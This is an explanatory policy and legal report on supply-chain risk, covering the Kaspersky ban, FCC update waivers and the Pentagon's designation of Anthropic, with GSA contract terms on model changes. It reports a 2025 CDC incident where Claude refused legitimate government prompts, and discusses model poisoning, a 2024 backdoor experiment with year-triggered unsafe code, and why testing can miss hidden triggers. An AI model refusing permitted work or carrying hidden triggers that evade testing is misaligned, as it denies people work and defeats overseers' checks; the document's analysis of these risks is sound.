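The ban rests on emergency economic powers and a 2019 executive order on technology supply chains. The order lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions that pose an "undue or unacceptable risk" to national security or to Americans' safety, if the supplier is owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes Russia. Kaspersky was the first company to receive a final ban under the order, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning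 Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*. The government had already barred Kaspersky from federal networks in 2017, as the law firm Sidley notes in *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services*, but the new ban also covered private customers.

The Commerce Department's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three reasons for the ban, one of which is that Kaspersky has to obey the Russian government. The company designs much of its software in Russia, and its founder and majority owner lives there. Russian law requires companies to cooperate with the country's security service, the FSB. Kaspersky did not dispute that it must comply with FSB requests.

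The Department was also concerned about access to data. Like CrowdStrike's sensor, antivirus software runs in the kernel, so it can inspect almost anything on a computer. Customers who take part in the Kaspersky Security Network also send the company data about suspicious files and programs. Kaspersky's threat indicators determine what counts as suspicious, and the company can change them daily. The Department argued that Kaspersky could use the same system to search for sensitive information. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated data or data that did not identify anyone. The Department answered that the company's leaders could change this policy at any time, and that Kaspersky's licence terms listed device identifiers and locations among the data it collected.

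The third reason is that Russia could use Kaspersky's updates to install malicious software, or have the company delay updates for chosen customers to leave them open to attack. Kaspersky pointed to its safeguards against malicious code, but the Department noted that the company could help Russian hackers without sending any. It could tell them which machines ran which software and share undisclosed flaws it had found in that software.

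The Department's published reasons describe what Kaspersky or Russia "could" do. The Department cites no case in which Kaspersky withheld an update or sent a malicious one. Its evidence of Russia's hostile intent is a 2020 indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, which it does not connect to Kaspersky.

This is a reasonable kind of evidence for a preventive measure. SolarWinds' customers ran a backdoor for more than eight months before anyone identified it, so a government that waits for proof of misuse may get it too late. But every antivirus company has this kind of access. Kaspersky differed from the others in its legal duty to a hostile government. The Pentagon could point to nothing similar when it called Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk in 2026.

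A test based on capability is also very hard for a company to pass. Kaspersky offered to change its US operations and staffing and add technical controls. The Department rejected the staffing changes because employees in Russia would still have access to the systems. It found that none of the proposed controls on data access would be "completely effective", a standard that few security measures could meet. It gave its detailed answers in an appendix kept confidential to protect business information, so outsiders can't judge how much risk the proposals would have removed.

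The Department also set aside the question of how well Kaspersky protected its customers. It explained that the risk depended on whether Russia could use the products against the United States. That is a fair account of the threat, but the Department did not compare it with the risk of losing the software. Customers who lose a good antivirus program are more exposed to ordinary criminals, and the published reasons include no estimate of how much more.

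### Two deadlines

The Commerce Department announced the ban on June 20, 2024. From July 20, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with Americans for the banned products. From September 29, it could not send them antivirus signatures or code updates, or operate the Kaspersky Security Network on their machines. Reselling the software or building it into other products became unlawful the same day. The ban did not cover training or purely informational services, and customers could legally keep using their copies.

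The second deadline did more harm to existing customers because it stopped Kaspersky from updating its signatures, the patterns that identify known malware. An antivirus program with old signatures still recognises old malware, but it misses more and more of what criminals are currently using. Kaspersky could also no longer repair flaws in the program itself. This matters because the program runs in the kernel, so customers who did nothing would have kept a program that had full access to their computers and could no longer be fixed.

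The ban therefore caused a version of one harm it was meant to prevent, since Kaspersky's customers would stop receiving signatures. But the Department gave everyone 101 days' notice. If Kaspersky secretly withheld updates from a few customers, they would have no reason to look for another product.

During those 101 days, the Department let Kaspersky keep sending updates to customers, even though it considered the channel dangerous. The delay was probably sensible, since an immediate cut-off would have left people unprotected before they had heard of the ban. It also shows that the Department did not treat an attack through Kaspersky as imminent.

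### The switch to UltraAV

Kaspersky decided to leave the US market and arranged for Pango Group to take over its customers, who numbered about one million according to MSPoweruser's *Kaspersky users have now been migrated to UltraAV*. On September 19, ten days before the deadline, Kaspersky sent them an update that removed its own program and installed Pango's antivirus, UltraAV.

Kaspersky had emailed customers about the move on September 5. But the email did not explain that the replacement would be automatic, according to a PCWorld report reposted in APH Networks' *Kaspersky just slipped a different antivirus onto subscribers’ PCs*. Some users thought they had been hacked, and some tried to uninstall UltraAV and failed. One customer who had received the email told Kaspersky's forum that UltraAV "simply showed up", SC Media reported. Kaspersky and Pango told SecurityWeek that they had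 contacted everyone with a valid email address. Other customers complained that they had heard nothing, but their addresses may have been out of date or they may have missed the message.

TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban* reported that users had no chance to accept or decline UltraAV, and presented the episode as an example of the danger the government had warned about. In one respect it was, because Kaspersky installed another company's security software on a very large number of computers without asking their owners, and could have installed something harmful in the same way.

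Nobody had seriously doubted that Kaspersky's updates could install software. The episode is not evidence that Russia directed the company or that Kaspersky wanted to hurt its customers. Any antivirus company with automatic updates, including an American one, could probably do the same.

The episode also strengthens the case for an orderly transfer. Kaspersky said on its forum that the update prevented a "gap in protection", according to HotHardware's *Kaspersky Antivirus Begins Forcing UltraAV On PCs As It Removes Itself*. Many people ignore emails about software, and without an automatic step they would have kept a program that no longer received virus signatures. Kaspersky could take this step only because the Department had left the update channel open until September 29.

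Kaspersky did not have to choose a replacement for its users. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that removing Kaspersky's software was fine but that installing a different antivirus "without warning or consent is bananas", SecurityWeek reported. Windows has its own antivirus, which normally turns on when another one is removed, so most users would still have had some protection.

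It would have been better if Kaspersky had shown users an on-screen message weeks before the transfer, offering UltraAV, another product or removal. It could then have removed its program from the machines of anyone who had not answered by the deadline. The Department set the dates but no rules for moving customers, and Kaspersky and Pango had a commercial interest in keeping subscribers together.

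### The FCC's exceptions for updates

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that emit radio signals, keeps a Covered List of equipment that Congress or national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. It cannot approve new models of anything on the list. In September 2024, the FCC announced that it would not approve equipment containing Kaspersky's antivirus software, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank. For some supply-chain risks, the government now appears to be using this list instead of the Commerce Department's powers, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026).

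The list originally named particular companies, such as Huawei. In December 2025 the FCC began adding whole classes of foreign-made products, starting with drones. It added home routers in March 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the government justified the router restriction partly by citing the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon hacking campaigns, in which attackers used foreign-made routers.

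These additions affected devices that people already owned. In October 2025, the FCC had adopted a rule against changing equipment on the list, even in small ways that normally need no application. When the FCC added foreign-made routers to the list, this rule would have blocked security patches for routers it had approved years earlier. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued the same day, suspended the rule for those patches until March 1, 2027. Drones already had a similar waiver.

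In May, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) moved both dates to at least January 1, 2029. The waiver covers software updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including security patches and changes that keep a device working with new operating systems. In July, a second FCC notice, *Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), gave power inverters and advanced robots the same treatment.

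| Product | Restriction on new products | Security updates for existing products |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky antivirus | New sales banned from July 20, 2024 | Banned from September 29, 2024 |
| Foreign-made drones | New models barred from December 22, 2025 | Allowed until at least January 1, 2029 |
| Foreign-made home routers | New models barred from March 23, 2026 | Allowed until at least January 1, 2029 |
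| Foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots | New models barred from July 28, 2026 | Allowed until at least January 1, 2029 |
| Covered equipment from named companies such as Huawei | New models barred | Not covered by these waivers |

The FCC made the exception because people will keep using these devices and need them to work safely. Industry groups had pressed it to reconsider, according to CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029* (2026). The hacking campaigns also support the exception. When the US Justice Department broke up a network of hijacked routers used by Volt Typhoon, it found that most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security patches. Blocking patches for millions more routers would have given such attackers more targets.

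The Chinese drone maker DJI made a similar argument against the ban on changes, warning that it would make both its drones and American airspace less safe. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wanted full recertification whenever a company named on the list changes a product, to prevent tampering after approval. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), issued in July, kept the waivers for drones and routers but required named companies to seek recertification for changes even to their unrestricted products.

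The FCC also proposed making the exception for software updates permanent. It asked whether the exception should cover all restricted equipment or only products listed because of where they were made. Under the narrower exception, a foreign-made router could receive patches but restricted Huawei equipment could not. The permanent rules were still pending in late October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

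Treating a distrusted company differently from a place of production makes sense. Foreign-made routers include models sold by American companies, and nobody has accused all their makers of answering to a hostile government. A household can also replace an antivirus program in minutes, often for free, while a new router costs money. But the waivers are so broad that a router from a company subject to Chinese law gets the same exception as one built in Taiwan for an American brand, unless the FCC has named the company.

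### Keeping the channel open or closing it

Leaving the channel open preserves the access that made the government distrust the supplier. The FCC's waivers allow updates based on their purpose, but manufacturers generally don't have to file anything before making the simplest class of changes. A hostile update described as a security patch could therefore reach customers by the same route as a real one. The FCC tentatively concluded that allowing updates would not add security risks, which is true only in the sense that the manufacturer already had this access before the restriction.

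Closing an update channel leaves known flaws unrepaired, and the harm depends on how quickly the product deteriorates without updates. Antivirus software becomes less useful within days. A router may work safely for months until someone finds a serious flaw. A customer-run AI model would keep answering questions as well as before, but anyone who found a way around its safeguards could keep using that method. A hosted model has no separate channel to close, so cutting off the developer would mean replacing the service or moving the model to someone else's servers.

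Inspecting each update before release would help against malicious ones, but the Commerce Department pointed out in Kaspersky's case that inspection can't make a supplier send good updates. A law can require updates, as the EU's new product rules do, but it may have little effect on a company whose own government orders it to withhold them.

A government can avoid both problems by removing the product. On October 19, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' services that use its models (Reuters, in KSL, *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*). The reasons included the transfer of data to China and the potential for malware (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*). Later that month the department ordered the removal of software made by Acronis, a Swiss security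 company that officials had scrutinised for years over alleged Russian ties (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny*).

Removal leaves no unpatched copies if agencies find every copy, but it can go further than the risk from updates justifies. DeepSeek has no access to copies of its weights that an American company runs on its own servers, just as Alibaba has no access to Airbnb's copies of Qwen. Removing a service that runs on such copies therefore protects only against faults that were there from the start.

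Removal is also easier to enforce on government computers than in millions of homes. For home routers, the FCC has mostly postponed the problem. If the waivers expire in 2029 without a permanent rule, restricted routers still in use will stop receiving patches when they are older and probably more vulnerable.

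## Anthropic and the Pentagon: is a vendor's own update a supply-chain risk?

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Department had to argue that the danger came from the company itself, because Anthropic, unlike Kaspersky, did not answer to a hostile government. A court in California threw out one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. The judges disagreed about whether a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm.

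### How a contract dispute became two designations

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

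In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required that term in all the Department's AI contracts from January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

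On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal designations on March 3. Within days, the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

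The designations rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2011 law about national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law that covers federal technology purchases more widely. Only the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and set aside the designation under the 2011 law on August 27. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, and on September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Anthropic therefore remains excluded from the Department's supply chain.

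The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Department considered essential. Neither ruling requires the Department to buy from Anthropic.

### What Anthropic can do to an installed copy

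Anthropic cannot alter or shut down Claude Gov once it is on the Department's systems, and an installed copy does not change by itself. The Department had warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but new data cannot reach an installed copy. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a replacement model.

Cloud companies and the Department test a replacement by giving it prompts that imitate real work, including the Department's intended uses, and comparing its answers with set baselines and people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

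These facts come mainly from declarations by Anthropic's own executives, which is a reason for caution. The government offered no evidence against them, though the Department and its contractors run the systems and were well placed to contradict the company. Government lawyers also relied on Anthropic's description of the testing in their arguments.

The government also pointed to a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even carelessness. Still, the incident shows that a model's safeguards can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work.

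Anthropic's technology also reaches the military outside Claude Gov, through some contractors that build products on Claude's API. If Anthropic hosts the model they use, it can change the filters or close the account. This would have been a stronger reason for concern than a kill switch in Claude Gov, but the Department's risk assessment did not make this argument. When government lawyers later raised the risk from subcontractors, Judge Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules appeared to have ways of dealing with it.

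### How the government's argument changed

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, also wrote the risk assessment. The four-page document is dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced its conclusion. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Department had crossed one of its red lines. In a declaration to the California court on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

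In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the final arguments, government lawyers told Judge Lin that real-time access was not the Department's true concern. They now described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a later version before delivering it.

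The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 had already asked what control Anthropic has over its models before and after delivery. The answers differ because Anthropic has no control over an installed copy but decides how to train the next one. The judges did not settle the question then. They refused to suspend the designation mainly because they thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported.

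In September the majority relied on ordinary updates to Claude rather than on poisoning, so its reasoning applies whether or not Anthropic hides what it does. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

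| Feared act | Where it appears | Could Anthropic do it? | Would the Department's tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling or altering Claude during an operation | Risk assessment of March 2; declaration of March 17 | No, for copies on the Department's systems | The question does not arise |
| Secretly poisoning a later version | Declaration of March 24 (update risk); final arguments in California | In principle, as could other AI developers | Possibly not |
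| Openly training a later version to refuse some military tasks | D.C. Circuit ruling of September 25 | Yes | Very probably, if the tests include those tasks |

Judge Lin treated the changes as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext. Other evidence supported her conclusion. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security just before he declared it a danger. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Since April, the government has discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its cybersecurity model, in several sensitive areas.

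A more charitable reading is that officials may have misunderstood the technology, learned the facts during the lawsuit and kept the part of their argument that still held. Michael's original assessment did mention hidden changes in later versions, as a lesser concern. But the designation had then lost its main reason, and the Department did not withdraw it and start again. A risk that comes only with a new version is also much less urgent than a kill switch, because the Department can avoid it for now by not installing that version.

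### Two definitions

The two laws define supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
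| What they might do it to | A national security system | A "covered article", such as an information technology product |
| Effects include | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Not a supply-chain risk | A supply-chain risk |

Judge Lin read the 2011 law as a defence against secret attacks. In her view, its verbs describe covert acts and hacks, and a company that argues openly about contract terms does neither. The law's history supports her reading. Lawfare traces the law to a foreign intelligence service's use of malware on a USB drive to break into classified networks. The Senate committee that proposed it worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other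 hostile elements".

The judge accepted that courts should defer to the military's predictions about security, but she found nothing to defer to because the government could not explain why a company that had negotiated openly for months would turn to sabotage. She argued that the law's limits on the Secretary's power would have no effect if he could designate any supplier he found too difficult to trust.

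Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion on the 2018 law. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes these definitions in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

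The wording of the 2018 law supports the majority's reading. Congress replaced "an adversary" in the 2011 definition with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2011 definition, so the two rulings do not directly contradict each other on what the laws mean.

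Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, and that a list beginning with sabotage covers only acts that are intentionally subversive and deceptive. If "manipulate" covered any skilful control of a product, Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage. She concluded that the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

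The majority's definition is very broad when applied to AI. Suppose a developer discovers that users can trick its model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and trains the next version to refuse. By the dictionary meanings, the developer has manipulated the model, because it skilfully controlled the model's operation, and denied a function, because it declined to allow a use. Yet this is routine safety work, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend this kind of correction.

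A defender of the ruling could reply that meeting the definition is not enough to exclude a supplier. The Secretary must also decide that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures will not work, and no sensible Secretary would exclude a supplier for blocking nerve-agent recipes. That is a fair reply, but how much these requirements limit the Secretary depends on how strictly courts enforce them. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude. Judge Lin, reviewing the 2011 law's similar requirement, found only boilerplate statements that less intrusive measures would not work.

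### Whether testing answers the fear

The government's lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Judge Lin was not persuaded because the government offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss a flaw Anthropic had introduced. The Department was also auditing the Claude software it already had and did not claim to have found anything malicious.

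The lawyers are partly right on the technical point. If a hidden behaviour appears in one request in a million, ten thousand random test prompts would have about a 1% chance of triggering it, and a competent saboteur would choose a trigger that testers were even less likely to try. Anthropic showed that such a trigger is possible in a 2024 experiment with models that wrote unsafe code when the prompt gave a certain year. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence against deliberate sabotage. However, Anthropic's ability to do this does not show that it would, and the government never identified a reason to think that it planned to.

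Testing works much better against an open restriction. If a new version refused 5% of questions about military targets, a hundred such questions would produce at least one refusal more than 99% of the time. The Department could then reject the version, ask Anthropic to change it or find another vendor. The D.C. Circuit majority based its ruling on this kind of change, which the Department's tests are best at finding.

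The majority answers that finding an unwanted change does not give the Department a better model. The Department can refuse to install a bad version, but it can't make Anthropic produce a good one. If it rejects every new version, its model will slowly fall behind those of its rivals. This is a serious problem for a military, and it would get worse the longer the Department depended on one supplier.

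But any customer has this problem when a supplier develops its product in a direction the customer dislikes. The usual answer is to change suppliers while the old product still works. An installed copy of Claude Gov would give the Department time to do that, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The "amber" argument is therefore a good reason not to depend on Anthropic for years, but weak support for the claim that the matter was too urgent for advance notice. The D.C. Circuit held that any error in skipping the notice required by the Department's statute was harmless, because Anthropic later received the Department's evidence, responded and lost. The court therefore did not need to find that the Department had been right to skip the notice. It also held that the need for speed justified hearing from the company afterwards.

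### Whether the fear is specific to Anthropic

Any developer could hide something in a new model. Judge Lin said that many of the Department's ordinary software suppliers could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. Some rivals keep more control than Anthropic does. OpenAI, for instance, can update its own classifiers on the military's classified network.

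The government therefore had to rely on trust. Its best argument is that risk depends on both ability and willingness, and that Anthropic had given the Department reasons to doubt its willingness. The company had said it would not support some lawful military tasks. According to Michael, its leaders had also said in a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny reports that media accounts in the court record identified it as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A commander might reasonably prefer a supplier that had never raised such questions.

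This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its two restrictions, and the telephone call was part of an offer to make exceptions to them. Nobody identified anything the company had done to stop the operation abroad, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. An executive's question to a contractor may justify asking the company what it meant, but it is far from showing a plan to poison a model.

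At the May 19 hearing, Judges Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might together be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But an argument from trust is hard to reconcile with a definition that ignores motive. If motive does not matter, every developer that trains restrictions into its models meets the definition, and Anthropic stands out only because it refused the Department's terms. Otherwise, the government needs some evidence that Anthropic intended harm, and the majority accepted that Anthropic did not.

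The theories also differ on what would have removed the risk. Anthropic could have answered the majority's concern about restrictions by agreeing to "all lawful uses" and training its models accordingly, but an agreement would not stop a saboteur. Government lawyers told Judge Lin that the Department feared secret changes regardless of its contractual rights, and she took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have prevented the designation. Agreeing might have shown goodwill, but in that case the designation worked as pressure to sign, which is how Hegseth had presented it on February 24.

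### Open limits and secret ones

Supporters of the designation argue that restrictions are dangerous even when a supplier states them openly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, criticised Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are vague. If Anthropic and the Department disagreed about whether an intelligence task counted as mass surveillance, soldiers might have to wait for lawyers, and a refusal when they urgently need an answer does the same damage even if the supplier is honest.

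The damage in that minute can be the same, but a disclosed limit gives the customer a much better chance of avoiding it. A planner who knows that Claude's terms exclude autonomous weapons can buy another model for them. With a hidden trigger, the planner learns of the problem only when the system fails. The limits in this case were also not technically enforced, although the model's training might have led it to refuse a forbidden task. If the Department had broken the terms, Anthropic could only have brought a contract claim or declined to supply the next version.

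Unclear terms are a problem that ordinary contracting can deal with. The parties can define the terms, agree in advance who decides doubtful cases, or walk away if they can't agree. The designation went much further than a refusal to buy from Anthropic. It also prohibited contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on the Department's work, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic estimated that the government's combined measures, including Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company, could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic had an interest in a high figure, but over a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about the consequences of working with it.

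Judge Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the May hearing, she had called the Department's actions a "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

The ruling could also discourage candour. If an openly stated limit can bring the same penalty as a concealed one, a supplier has less reason to tell the Department what its model should not do. Amodei's view that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons was useful safety information even if the Department disagreed with it. The Department could respond that it welcomes warnings and objects only when a supplier turns them into prohibitions. That position is coherent, but it does not make a supplier that insists on a prohibition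 a saboteur. A contract could reflect the Department's position by requiring developers to report a model's weaknesses while leaving the military to decide on its use.

### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the panel or all of the court's judges. It argued that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

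The request was apparently still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the government. Three cases are too few to support a forecast well, but the dissent and the novelty of the legal question also make a rehearing more likely than usual.

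The government appealed Judge Lin's preliminary order of March 26 to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still on hold when Judge Lin issued her final ruling in August. A new D.C. Circuit decision would not automatically settle the California case, because the 2011 law has its own definition of supply-chain risk and Judge Lin also ruled on constitutional grounds.

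## US contract terms on model updates, safeguards and withdrawal

A contract can settle in advance much of what Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about in court: who is told about a new model, who tests it, who sets its limits and who may switch it off. Four sets of US government rules bear on these questions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, wrote a standard clause for AI purchases. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda on buying AI. FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, has rules on giving notice of changes. The Pentagon stated its own demands in an AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026.

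### GSA's clause

GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, at the end of September. The clause is a class deviation, a standing exception to GSA's own regulations that lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover models that contractors use only internally.

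Before a contractor withdraws or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor while the old model still runs. The agency gets at least 30 days to compare the two models if the successor is a major version, and at least 15 if it is a minor one. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy this structure, but warns that "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access.

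The contractor must also report changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards, or make answers worse or less truthful within seven days of identifying them. The report must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found. Because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem, the report can arrive well after the change takes effect. Anthropic needed more than a week to trace the idle-session bug in Claude Code, so an agency relying on a similar notice might have heard about the bug after the fix.

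Contractors have to report loosening a filter, but they have to report tightening one only if the change makes the system perform worse. Blocking more legitimate requests probably counts as worse performance, but the contractor makes that judgment first. Agencies may care at least as much about new refusals as about weaker safeguards.

In the June draft, GSA asked for 30 days' written notice before any planned material change, including a change of model. For emergency changes, it asked for immediate notice and a description of any available rollback (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Treating emergencies separately makes sense, because a vendor that finds a dangerous flaw should not have to wait a month to fix it.

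GSA also asked the public whether the June draft adequately addressed changes that could "covertly affect" the government's data or decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A duty to give notice does little against covert changes, since a supplier that hides a change will not report it. Testing helps more, though any search for a hidden trigger can miss it.

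The final clause lets agencies run their own automated tests on the live system as their staff use it, and requires the contractor to make best efforts to supply the tools. Zava points out that a demonstration on a separate copy would not show how the working service behaves. Testing the live system also covers the filters, instructions and routing around the model, which a test of the weights alone would miss.

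In the drafts, GSA reserved the right to keep its tests secret. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) objected to "undisclosed, bespoke government standards" and asked for widely available tests. BSA is a trade association defending the interests of its members, which include OpenAI and Microsoft, but its objection has some merit because a contractor can't easily fix a failure it can't reproduce. However, a developer can train a model to do well on a published test without improving it at anything else. The June draft offered a partial compromise. Before holding a contractor liable for the cost of replacing a biased model, the government had to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the complaint and fix the problem.

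An agency that dislikes a new version can stop using it. GSA reserved the right to suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with performance problems. Suspending the new model does not bring back the old one, so the agency may have to choose between a replacement that failed its tests and no service. If the government instead terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

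### When the contractor does not control the model

Many agencies buy AI from a contractor that builds its product on another company's model. BSA, a software trade group, complained that these contractors cannot "flow up" requirements, meaning impose them on the model's developer. A small software company, for example, has little power to make OpenAI or Google keep an old model running.

GSA partly accepted this. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days of learning of it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. Suppose a benefits office uses an assistant that a contractor built on a hosted model, and the developer gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the model. The contractor tells the office a week later, but the successor does not reach the government's version of the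 service until day 40. The office then has 20 days to test it instead of the clause's minimum of 30, even though the contractor may have met all its obligations under the clause.

Customers can lose their testing tools at the same time as a model. Zava notes that OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation dashboard and its API on November 30, 2026, the day Anthropic was due to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer that used OpenAI's tools to compare Claude versions would have had to rebuild its tests while relying on them to make a decision.

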